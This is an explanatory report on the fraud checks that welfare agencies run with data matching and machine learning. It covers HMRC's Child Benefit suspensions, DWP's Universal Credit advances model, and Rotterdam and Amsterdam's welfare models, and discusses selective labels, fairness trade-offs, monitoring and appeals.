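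Of those enquiries, 61% ended in a finding that the claimant was ineligible, compared with 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks. HMRC took this as support for suspending payments before questioning claimants. However, 1,411 entitled families temporarily lost their payments.

HMRC planned to have experienced staff from another benefit, tax credits, run the full programme, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Checking payroll records takes some judgment, since a payment may be a pension or come from a foreign employer. HMRC considered this check too complicated for the temporary staff, so it moved it to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension.

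Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed this at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the programme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change. A cross-government board had recommended the wider use of the data after seeing the pilot's results, but HMRC did not tell it about the new order of checks and was not obliged to. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave a different reason in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), saying that staff had wanted to streamline the process as it grew. The two explanations are compatible, but the one about staffing is more useful to other agencies because it shows that a recruitment delay can weaken a safeguard without anyone deciding it is unnecessary.

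Two other changes made things worse. The same workshop lengthened the letter used for travel to most European countries to 14 pages with more than 70 questions, and nobody tested it on claimants. The matching also covered five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some parents came under suspicion because of absences that had ended before their child was born.

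### Staff made every suspension

Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end awards. Staff made each suspension manually, following guidance and considering circumstances such as a request for more time.

There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the person making the suspension had only a travel match, the results of a few simple checks (such as whether the claimant had died or worked abroad for the state) and a procedure that stopped payment as soon as an enquiry opened. The payroll record, which might have changed his mind, came later. He was in the same position as Hanne's caseworker in October.

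Lack of time was probably less of a problem than lack of information. HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in its busiest week. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), a summary of a letter to MPs, HMRC had taken on 180 additional counter-fraud staff. If all of them opened enquiries, that is about 29 each that week. They also had other work, including reading the evidence that claimants sent in, but they were handling far fewer new cases than a clerk who confirms 200 flags a day.

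Families in Northern Ireland fared particularly badly. Many of them fly from Belfast and return through Dublin, then drive home across a land border where nobody records their arrival. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) turned out to be eligible.

### How HMRC found out

HMRC's targets for the programme covered the number of ineligible claims and the money saved. It had none for the experience of claimants, although it did count their telephone calls. The National Audit Office's weekly figures show what it could have seen:

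| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 403 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 1,486 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 |

HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the rise alone did not prove a fault. But calls nearly tripled in the week of 29 September, while new enquiries grew by less than 50%. HMRC says it realised around mid-October that it had to act, but it opened more enquiries in the week of 20 October than in any other week. Formal complaints about Child Benefit checks did not increase, so an agency that relied on complaints alone would not have detected the problem.

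At about the same time, Members of Parliament passed on cases, and journalists found families who had lost payments because of flights they never took. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* credits its own reporting and the Guardian's with exposing the faulty data.

Within two to four weeks, HMRC stopped opening new enquiries, apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and let them confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It trained the new staff to run a simplified payroll check on everyone it had suspended, which led it to restore 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. Backdating replaced the missed payments but did not make up for bills paid late. HMRC also offered compensation for financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each.

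The temporary staff were able to learn a simplified check within weeks, which suggests that HMRC could have taught it to them before August. This check was less thorough and favoured the claimant in doubtful cases, which seems the right way for a quick check to err when the alternative is stopping a family's money.

### Why 71%, 59% and 38% all circulate

Marks told the Treasury Committee in January 2026 that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants as eligible, which he gave as 71%, and had found 1,109, or just under 5%, ineligible. Newspapers ran headlines about 17,000 families based on these figures, which are still in use. The National Audit Office reported that by April 59% had been confirmed as eligible, 38% were ineligible and 3% were undecided.

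It would be natural to suppose that HMRC had changed its mind about thousands of families, but most of the difference has other causes. HMRC had made recording mistakes. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) reports that the early counts wrongly included people whose cases staff had assessed but never opened. Marks (2026), in a letter to the committee that September, gave a corrected series. It can be set beside what HMRC had said at the time:

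| End of month | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected | Still open, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 | | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The corrected number of eligible claimants never fell, and rose from 12,800 in December to 14,400 in July, which is 61% of the total. The number found ineligible rose from 1,000 to 9,600 in two months because HMRC was closing the cases of people who had not satisfied it that they lived in the country.

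Many of the people counted as ineligible had never replied to HMRC. In January, Marks described 5,600 open cases in which the claimant had not responded to letters or calls and was therefore "deemed to have left the country". Under HMRC's procedure, people who did not respond lost their payments and were then counted as ineligible. The published tables do not separate them from people whom an officer had found, on the evidence, to be living abroad.

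Failure to reply is stronger evidence of ineligibility here than in most benefit checks, because parents still living in the UK have more reason than those who have emigrated to contact HMRC when they stop receiving £27 a week. But people also fail to reply because they move house, fall ill or give up on a 14-page letter. If one in ten of the 5,600 was entitled, the share of wrongful suspensions would rise from 61% to about 63%. The number of claimants classed as ineligible has already fallen by about 300 since February, as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence. The Department for Work and Pensions is more cautious, and counts most cases where people do not take part in its annual review as "inconclusive".

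There is probably some error in the other direction too. The auditors think that accepting a telephone call without documents made it easier to confirm eligibility, so a few of the 14,400 may have been living abroad.

The National Audit Office's press release for the report, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, refers to over 8,000 eligible claimants. This figure seems to include the 8,829 people whom HMRC had cleared through an enquiry, but not the 5,327 whose payments were restored after the payroll check. Both groups lost payments, so as of April HMRC had wrongly suspended payments to 14,156 people.

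These percentages therefore measure different things. The 59% and the later 61% show how often HMRC suspended an entitled person. The 38% is the precision of the travel match as HMRC counted it, including the people who never replied. The 71% was an interim count that HMRC has since corrected, and it should no longer be used.

### How much the payroll check would have prevented

Most accounts of the affair blame the missing payroll check. The auditors' figures allow a rough test of that:

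| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (before any contact) | 5,327 (after suspension) |
| Cleared by an enquiry | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |
| Eligible people suspended | 1,411 | 14,156 |

If HMRC had made the simplified check first, it would not have suspended the 5,327 people whom the check later cleared, who made up 38% of those wrongly suspended. It would still have suspended 18,467 claimants, of whom 8,829, nearly half, were eligible. The more careful check from the pilot might have cleared more people, or fewer, because it also had stricter rules on what counted as evidence of a British job. It could not have helped self-employed parents, because they are not on the payroll system.

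The larger cause was HMRC's decision, made for the pilot and kept for the rollout, to stop payment before asking any questions. The pilot's hit rate of 61% would have fallen short of the 67% threshold for suspensions at the invented British agency. HMRC's real costs may differ, but it compared the pilot's hit rate with that of other checks, not with the harm of a wrongful suspension. Its assessment before the rollout had described the effect on eligible people as a small administrative burden.

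### The redesign, the savings and the auditors' view

HMRC began again in March 2026 with the steps in a different order. Staff now check payroll records before they contact anyone. Claimants then have at least a month to reply, during which payments continue. If HMRC suspends payment, claimants have a further month before it makes a final decision. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. It has shortened the form and asks for two kinds of evidence of residence instead of four.

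It opened only 50 cases a week at first, and a separate team checked how staff handled every one. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, of which almost half had ended in a finding of ineligibility, according to Marks. He compares this with 39% in the first rollout. The comparison is premature because people who can prove that they live in Britain tend to do so early, so the share found ineligible starts low. In the first rollout, it rose from 8% of closed cases at the end of December to 41% two months later, and the new rate could well rise too.

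Even if the rate stays near a half, about half of the people who get a letter will be entitled to the benefit, much the same share as the first rollout would have had with a payroll check at the start. But these people now have to answer a letter, and most of them should not lose a payment.

The first rollout saved money. HMRC puts the gross savings at £60 million, against the £128 million it had expected for the year. That is about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims. Child Benefit for one child comes to about £1,400 a year, so the estimate presumably includes several years of payments that HMRC would otherwise have made. Some of the claims may be for more than one child. The estimate also counts as savings any payments stopped because an entitled person never replied.

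HMRC had projected savings of £366 million over five years, a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The Treasury usually expects at least £3. Marks now expects the savings to be lower. To limit the shortfall, HMRC proposes to look further back in the travel records. It would then be deliberately using a window close to the five years it used by accident, but with safeguards against enquiries into absences from before the award.

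The National Audit Office found weak governance and too little attention to claimants, but it wants HMRC to keep trying new methods. It recommends that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it cannot staff a programme as planned, state how much risk it will accept, and measure what happens to claimants as well as to fraud. In Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee similarly commended the pilot and called the rollout "poorly managed". This assessment seems right. Before the travel data, HMRC had no reliable way to find people who left the country without saying so, and the match found thousands of them. A letter giving people a month to reply would probably have found most of them too, though wrongful payments would have continued for a few more weeks.

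### What the three programmes have in common

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Child Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that went | Officers' enquiries into when people had earned the money | A person's judgment of whether there was fraud | Payroll check before suspension |
| Who decided | Ministers, on officials' advice | The state agency | Staff at a workshop |
| Error that rose | False debts | False findings of fraud | Wrongful suspensions |
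| How it came to light | Complaints, press, tribunals, then a test case | Appeals, press, a lawsuit | Calls, press, members of Parliament |
| Time before it stopped | About three years after going online | Nearly two years | About three months |

These errors came from simple rules, not machine learning. Robodebt divided total income by the number of fortnights, MiDAS applied a similar rule to quarterly wages, and the Child Benefit match flagged departures without a return. These methods and their weaknesses were easy to explain. A similar system built by an agency in the EU might well fall outside the AI Act because it would be rules-only software. Regulations for "AI in government" that leave out simple data matching would not have covered any of the three.

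Having a person make the final decision did not help much either. British staff made every suspension, people took part in thousands of wrong fraud findings in Michigan, and Australian officers applied averaging by hand before the computer did. In each case the person worked from the same incomplete record as the software. The checks that had worked added new information, such as a payslip or evidence of a current job.

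All three programmes also decided against recipients who did not reply. Australia gave them a debt based on averaged income, Michigan found that they had committed fraud, and Britain ended their awards. This let each agency finish large numbers of cases cheaply, but it made the quality of a decision depend on whether the recipient had received and understood a letter. A human reviewer has little to assess when the file contains no reply. An agency that wants to keep human checks effective should therefore have someone look for independent evidence before it treats a missing reply as proof, particularly if it already holds that evidence, as HMRC did.

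These cases are weak evidence of how often removing a check does harm. They are well documented because they went badly, and an agency that removes an unnecessary check without harming anyone does not face a public inquiry. Nobody has published comparable error rates for the manual work that came before Robodebt or MiDAS. But the cases show how quickly a mistake can spread once a check has gone. In Britain it took a single workshop and about three months, and the board that had recommended the programme did not know that the check had moved. That board now asks departments once a year to declare any changes in how they use shared data.

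## Human control over training, testing and changes

HMRC's staff had to agree on a new procedure before the payroll check could be moved, but a predictive model can change without one. Once someone retrains it on last year's cases, it may flag different people. Human control of such a model therefore has to start with the cases used to train it.

### What a fraud model learns from

A fraud-screening model learns from claims that reviewers have labelled "correct" or "incorrect", but the reviewers opened only some of the files. The training data therefore mix up which claims were wrong with which claims somebody chose to look at. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

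Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims from the north of a city and 10,000 from the south, and 5% of each group are incorrect. The northern office has more staff, so it reviews 20% of its claims, while the southern office reviews 10%. Both offices pick claims at random, and the reviewers find every error in the claims they review.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 500 | 500 |
| Claims reviewed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
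| Errors found | 100 | 50 |
| Errors found ÷ claims reviewed | 5% | 5% |
| Errors found ÷ all claims | 1% | 0.5% |

If an analyst labels every unreviewed claim "correct", the model learns the pattern in the last row, where northerners look twice as risky as southerners solely because of staffing differences.

Later reviews can then seem to confirm the model's mistake. If the agency divides next year's 3,000 reviews in proportion to predicted risk, the north again gets 2,000 and the south 1,000. Reviewers again find 100 errors in the north and 50 in the south, so the model seems to have been right. If the agency starts with the riskiest claims and works down, all 3,000 reviews go to the north. Reviewers then find 150 errors in the north and none in the south, where they checked no claims. Collecting more data in the same way does not break this feedback loop.

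Leaving the unreviewed claims out of the training data would solve the problem here, but only because both offices chose files at random. If southern officers had instead picked the 1,000 claims that looked oddest and found 200 errors, the reviewed claims would make the south look four times as risky as the north.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Random reviews.** An agency can review some claims at random, whatever the model predicts, so that its data include people it would not have suspected. At the invented British agency, 1,500 random checks would find about 45 errors. Using the earlier costs, the checks would do about £660,000 more harm than good, mostly because of the trouble they cause claimants. Reading the files without contacting anyone would cost only about £150,000, but would miss errors that can't be found in the files. Forty-five errors are too few to train a model on, so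 a random sample is more useful for testing.

**Weighting by the chance of review.** If the agency records how likely each claim was to be reviewed, it can weight each reviewed claim by 1 divided by that chance. In the example, 100 ÷ 0.20 and 50 ÷ 0.10 both give 500, which is the right answer. But the estimates can vary a lot by chance. If Hanne's agency reviews 1% of its unflagged claims, it should find about six errors, each standing for 100. Finding three or nine by luck would change the estimate from 600 to 300 or 900. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of claim that nobody ever reviews.

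An agency can label fraud and honest mistakes separately in its training data. A model that learns from a single "incorrect" label will give similar scores to fraudulent and mistaken claims that look alike. With separate labels, the agency could investigate likely fraud and send a clearer form to people who probably made a mistake. However, each label will have fewer examples, and officers will have to judge intent, which they will do inconsistently. People who lost benefit because they did not reply need a third label, "unknown".

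Removing nationality from a model stops it from using nationality directly, but length of residence, type of housing or a recent first job may carry much of the same information. Removing all of those as well makes the model less accurate for everybody. If an agency stops collecting nationality, it can also no longer test for differences between nationalities in the model's results.

Analysts can reweight the training data, giving extra weight to a group such as migrants with correct claims, so that the model makes fewer mistakes about them. This can directly narrow the gap in error rates between groups, but it may increase other errors. Someone also has to decide which groups to consider, which is not mainly a technical decision.

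### When an override is good training data

Each time an officer overrides a model, the agency gets a new label for training. Agencies often hope these labels will improve the model, but that depends on what the officer knew. Officers at Hanne's agency upheld 3,615 flags, of which 1,455 were on correct claims. If the agency trains its next model on their decisions, 40% of the claims labelled incorrect will actually be correct. Measured against those decisions, the old model's precision will also appear to be 50% instead of 33%. If many of the 1,455 people have irregular wages, the new model will treat irregular wages as even riskier than the old one did.

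An officer's decision is a good training label when the officer used evidence the model did not have and decided without seeing the model's score. The caseworker who phoned Hanne's employer in March met the first condition. A quick click on "confirm" meets neither, and using it as a label does little more than feed the model's own output back into training. It seems better to treat such agreements as missing labels, even though that leaves fewer training examples.

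Hanne's October file also needs a correction. It is marked "incorrect" and will stay that way in the training data unless somebody links the appeal result to it. Overrides also provide no information about the claims a model missed, because officers never open those claims.

### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning since 2021 to screen requests for Universal Credit advances. These advances are for people who cannot cover their bills until their first regular payment arrives, and they must be repaid. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and an employee approves or declines the requests it refers.

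A redacted data protection assessment from DWP shows that the department knew about the labelling problem. It had trained the model on older claims judged by a fraud investigator, and the assessment lists biases and mistakes in that history as a risk. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's public register, describes the department's main response. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral, and some requests that the model rated low-risk are mixed in. This is sensible and should produce much better labels than showing staff a score and asking them to agree.

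The fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred them and how often an employee then declined the request, which the department counts as a correct referral. It gives ratios but not the underlying rates, so the last column below assumes that 20% of referrals in each comparison group were correct.

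| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Share of referrals correct | Wrong referrals per request, on the 20% assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times | 1.6 times |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
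| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The model referred people aged 66 or older 49 times as often as the comparison group, but this age group made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP treats a result as good when both ratios point the same way. It concluded that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups, and decided to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Overall, it saw "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept using the model. Referred requests that staff approved took a median of one day longer to pay.

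The test of "pointing the same way" is a poor one. Couples pass it because both of their ratios are below 1. Yet the model refers couples almost as often as single people, and those referrals are right only a quarter as often, which suggests that it refers too many couples. (Average hit rates can mislead, because a few blatant frauds can raise one group's average, so this is a sign and not proof.)

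The nationality gap also shows that leaving a variable out may achieve little. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects European citizens' rights in Britain, looked into the model after reports of discrimination. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that DWP's confidential data satisfied the IMA that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor. The IMA closed the matter. It may have examined a newer version than the one in the table. But both findings could be true of the same model, because other variables can produce a gap of 2.27 even when nationality is not an input.

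On disability the evidence conflicts. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In the 2024–25 figures, people who reported an illness were referred much *less* often. DWP now says that reporting an illness is not a measure of disability in the legal sense, so the newer figure does not settle whether disabled people fare worse. The department will not analyse a protected characteristic unless at least 70% of the people concerned have answered the question about it, and among those the model referred too few had. Age was the only one it could test. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud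 algorithm?*

### Is the advances model worth having?

DWP says the model is about three times as effective as a random control group. That ratio alone does not show what share of referrals are correct, because the share also depends on how common fraud is. About 20% of referrals would be correct if 7% of requests were fraudulent, but only about 3% would be correct if 1% of requests were fraudulent.

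The department says its control group combines random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the model could not score above 2, because half of the control group would have the same fraud rate as the referrals, but DWP reports 2.9. Perhaps it sampled the same percentage of each kind, or adjusted the result afterwards. Publishing the calculation would clear this up.

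The model's direct savings are small. In a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), Schofield, then the department's top official, said that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests referred by the model over three years, saving less than £5 million, or at most about £710 each. By comparison, DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud indirectly. This may well be true, but it does not show how much the model contributed. The department did not tell Trendall whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost. DWP also has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances, and infers the level from its wider statistics.

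Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment". The department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about the assessment on 10 July, and the committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September. Any such assessment should report the precision of referrals, the same ratios by age and nationality before and after retraining, and the cost of running the model.

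UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that MPs were still asking in October how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals staff upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the rates. The advances model may still be in use, because the reply would also be true of a model that sends requests to an employee who decides on payment.

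### Why the groups cannot all be equal

The table's results for non-UK nationals are the hardest to judge. Referrals were about as likely to be correct for them as for UK nationals, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But the model referred non-UK nationals much more often, so those with legitimate requests were probably more than twice as likely to face a check as UK nationals with legitimate requests.

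This conflict is mathematical, so better programming will not remove it. In the example of the city's two halves, if 5% of northern claims and 10% of southern claims are actually incorrect, a model could still have equal error rates by catching 80% of incorrect claims and wrongly flagging 5% of correct ones in both halves.

| | North (5% incorrect) | South (10% incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 400 | 800 |
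| Wrong flags | 475 | 450 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 8.75% | 12.5% |
| Precision | 46% | 64% |

A flag is now less likely to be correct in the north of the city than in the south, so an officer who gives every flag the same weight will be too hard on northerners. To raise northern precision to 64% while still catching 80% of errors, the agency would have to cut the northern false positive rate to about 2.4%. Among people with correct claims, southerners would then be twice as likely as northerners to be flagged. Flagging the same share of each group would make both precision and the false positive rate differ between the groups.

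In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the researchers behind the Allegheny County study, published a proof that when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a model cannot have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates all at once.

Somebody therefore has to choose, and the choice should depend on what a flag does. If it suspends payment, equal false positive rates seem to matter most, because they determine how likely an entitled person is to lose money. If it only suggests where an officer might look, equal precision is easier to defend, because it stops officers from learning to distrust one group's claims more than the evidence justifies. An agency should also check its evidence before accepting that two groups differ in risk. In the first example, the north looked twice as risky although the true rates were the same.

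### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare for re-examination. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, an analysis of the model and its training data, which they had obtained. The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations and used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' notes. It could not interpret the text of the notes, and for some it registered only that a caseworker had written something, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. The journalists also reported that the training labels did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. The city's auditors had warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year.

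Amsterdam knew about these problems and tried to avoid them with Smart Check, a model to select new welfare applications for investigation. The fullest account is *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Smart Check used only 15 variables and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each variable adds to a score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

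The first version of Amsterdam's Smart Check model still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The city reweighted the training data, which largely closed the gap in tests. It then tried the model on live applications in 2023. Smart Check flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. It also now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Amsterdam ended the project late that year, after spending about €500,000.

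A plausible explanation for the correction's failure is that dividing the 3,400 cases by nationality and outcome left very few in each group, so the reweighting partly fitted chance patterns in the old data. New applicants may also have differed from the people officers used to investigate. The pilot was small enough that chance could have contributed too.

Smart Check's failure suggests that a fairness test on old cases cannot replace a trial on new ones. It is weaker support for the conclusion critics could draw, that a fair fraud model is impossible, because it was only one model. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes people on benefits, had opposed the project because it objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, and better data would not have answered that objection. The city deserves credit for measuring the results and acting on them before the model reached all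 applicants.

### Choosing claims for Targeted Case Review

DWP now faces similar questions on a much larger scale. Under Targeted Case Review, staff ask Universal Credit claimants for documents to check that their payments are right. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, says the department expects to review more than two million people by the end of the decade. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in November 2026 that the department was testing a machine-learning model to help select claimants for review. Staff will still decide every case.

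According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited by IBTimes UK, only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. If that continued for two million reviews, nearly 1.6 million people would have to produce documents although nothing was wrong. DWP's own statistics for the year to March 2026 show an overpayment in 21 of every 100 Universal Credit claims, so the supposedly targeted reviews seem to find errors about as often as random selection would. The comparison is rough, because the annual statistics use a more thorough check and the periods may differ. Still, the new model would not have to be very accurate to improve on the current targeting, which is a fair argument for trying one.

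How much claimants gain from any improvement depends on how DWP uses it. If the model raised the hit rate to 42%, DWP could find the same number of errors with half as many reviews, and far fewer people with correct claims would be reviewed. It could instead carry out the same number of reviews and find twice as many errors.

The training data need as much care as they did for advances. If the model learns from earlier reviews, it will also learn how the department picked them. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes earlier pilots on living together, self-employment, capital and housing. Big Brother Watch says that fairness analyses found disparities in pilot models too. A convincing trial would split reviews at random between the model, the present method and a random draw, without telling reviewers which method had selected each case. It would then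 compare the errors found, including underpayments, and the number of people whose reviews found no error.

The department's current permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, has said that the trial will follow existing safeguards and that DWP will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected. That commitment would be stronger if the department also specified what level of performance it expects.

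### Control after launch

Retraining changes who gets a flag, so it needs approval just as a new rule does. Headline figures are not enough to approve a change, because they can stay the same while the people flagged change. Suppose Hanne's agency retrains its model, and the old and new versions each make 7,250 flags with a precision of 33%. If the two versions agree on only 5,000 claims, the new one flags 2,250 people whom the old one would not have flagged. The person approving the change should see who these people are and read some of their files before the switch.

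According to DWP's register entry, the department retrains the advances model after "a significant reduction in performance" or when a fairness assessment identifies disparities. The entry gives no figure for "significant". For fairness, the department treats a disparity as notable if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25. This rule of thumb is simple to apply but doesn't account for how many people a disparity affects or what happens to them.

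An agency also needs to keep each version of its system and the data behind it, or it cannot explain a decision that someone challenges later. Keeping this data conflicts with privacy. DWP's data protection assessment allows training data to be kept for 14 months, and says that keeping it longer for a legal challenge would require a new assessment.

Testing a new model on a small group first limits the damage if the model is bad. Public Law Project reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) admitted one of its pilot models "did not work very well at first", and promised to test new ones on a small group before a wider rollout. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* (2026) found that the department tests and refines ideas first, but that staff need clearer guidance on how much risk they may take. However, Tech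 Monitor quotes a DWP official, Couling, who told MPs he was "resisting the urges of lots of people around me to go faster".

A pilot can be large enough to measure precision but far too small to test fairness. With 200 flags and a precision of 33%, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points either way. If 20 of those flags concern people over 55, the margin for them is about 21 points. An agency should therefore expand in steps and wait for the outcomes of each before taking the next. It also has to keep the procedure the same, because good pilot results are little guide to a rollout that drops one of the pilot's checks, as the National Audit Office found with Child Benefit.

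**Monitoring.** Fraudsters adapt, wages rise and benefit rules change, so a model can get worse while its code stays the same. UKAuthority reported that DWP was running fairness analysis every week. Weekly figures can reveal a sudden fault, such as a broken data feed, but analysing small groups takes months of data. The number of flags and the override rate can reveal problems long before anyone appeals.

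**Public registers.** A register lists the algorithms an agency uses and describes each in a standard form. The British one had 125 entries by April 2026, nearly all added since the start of 2025. DWP's entry for the advances model describes its purpose and safeguards, but DWP left 17 fields blank, saying the details could help criminals. Caroline Selman of Public Law Project, quoted by Trendall, points out that nobody can appeal against these omissions as they could under freedom of information law. It is reasonable to keep secret the variables that raise a score, but harder to see how a fraudster would benefit from knowing how many cases the model was trained on or how many requests it refers.

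Even a full register entry leaves a lot out. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's entry for a rules-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. They held workshops with eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices. The participants identified hazards that the entry alone did not reveal, such as performance getting worse over time and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. The group was small, but the exercise is inexpensive and other agencies could easily copy it. De Troya and colleagues also cite Rotterdam's auditors, who could not tell whom that city's register was meant to inform. Most claimants will probably never open a register. Registers seem more useful to journalists, advisers and auditors, and to the officials who fill them in, who may discover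 questions about the tool that nobody can answer.

DWP's entry names a responsible post, the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service. This helps, but the same service runs the model, and a manager who has promised savings from a system has reasons to delay stopping it. A second person outside the service should also have the power to stop the model. Both should apply conditions written before launch, such as a maximum share of wrong suspensions or a maximum gap between groups.

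An agency also needs a plan for handling claims while a model is stopped. Before DWP had the advances model and its other data checks, everyone who wanted an advance had to attend a face-to-face appointment. If stopping the model meant immediately bringing back those appointments for more than a million requests a year, the person with the power to stop it would hesitate to do so. An agency could instead plan to pay all but the most obviously suspicious requests for a few weeks, and decide in advance how much fraud it would accept.

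## Errors the agency does not see

Because an agency employs people to look for overpayments, it can decide how much fraud to accept while a model is off. Hardly anyone looks for underpayments. When Hanne lost her allowance in October, her agency recorded that it had found and stopped an overpayment. If she had not appealed, that record would still stand, and the agency would count her case as a success.

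| What went wrong | How the agency usually finds out | What its records show if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It paid someone who was not entitled | Data matches, fraud checks, annual samples | A correct claim |
| It refused or cut off someone who was entitled | The person complains or appeals | A correct refusal, or a saving |
| An entitled person never applied | It rarely does | Nothing |

An agency that judges itself by its own files will tend to think it is too generous. Each new fraud check finds overpayments, which gives the agency a reason to add another, but no routine check counts the people it wrongly refused. Britain's annual sample is a partial exception, because it looks for underpayments as well as overpayments.

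### Do appeals correct the errors?

Officials often reply that anyone with a legitimate complaint can appeal. For an appeal to correct a wrongful decision, several things have to be true of the same person:

1. She gets notice of the decision.
2. She understands the reason for it.
3. She has evidence that it is wrong, or can get it.
4. She can reach someone in time.
5. Somebody independent hears her and can change the result.

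Hanne's agency wrongly acted against 1,455 people after its officers had reviewed the flags. Suppose that 90% of them get the notice, 70% of those understand the reason, 70% of those have the evidence, 60% of those reach someone in time, and 90% of those get a fair hearing. Together, these rates mean that appeals correct only about 350 of the 1,455 mistakes, though no single rate looks scandalous. The agency made 3,615 adverse decisions, so it would see about 10% of them overturned, although about 40% were wrong.

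*Going after the gogos*, a 2025 factsheet on welfare fraud from the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African research organisation, points out that many people on low incomes do not keep the same contact details. They may miss a letter or text message from the grants agency and not know that it is reviewing them until the money stops.

The same agency's most common reason for refusing one of its grants is "alternative income source identified". Applicants cannot tell from this reason which payment the agency means.

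Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that a person can fully understand a decision and still be unable to challenge it. He collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions on benefits, jobs, credit and other matters. Of the resolved cases, people won 101 of the 109 in which they had obtained some evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 in which they had obtained none. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of access to evidence, as Stewart accepts. Strong cases attract lawyers who can get evidence, one person coded all the cases, and people who gave up before reaching a lawyer are not included.

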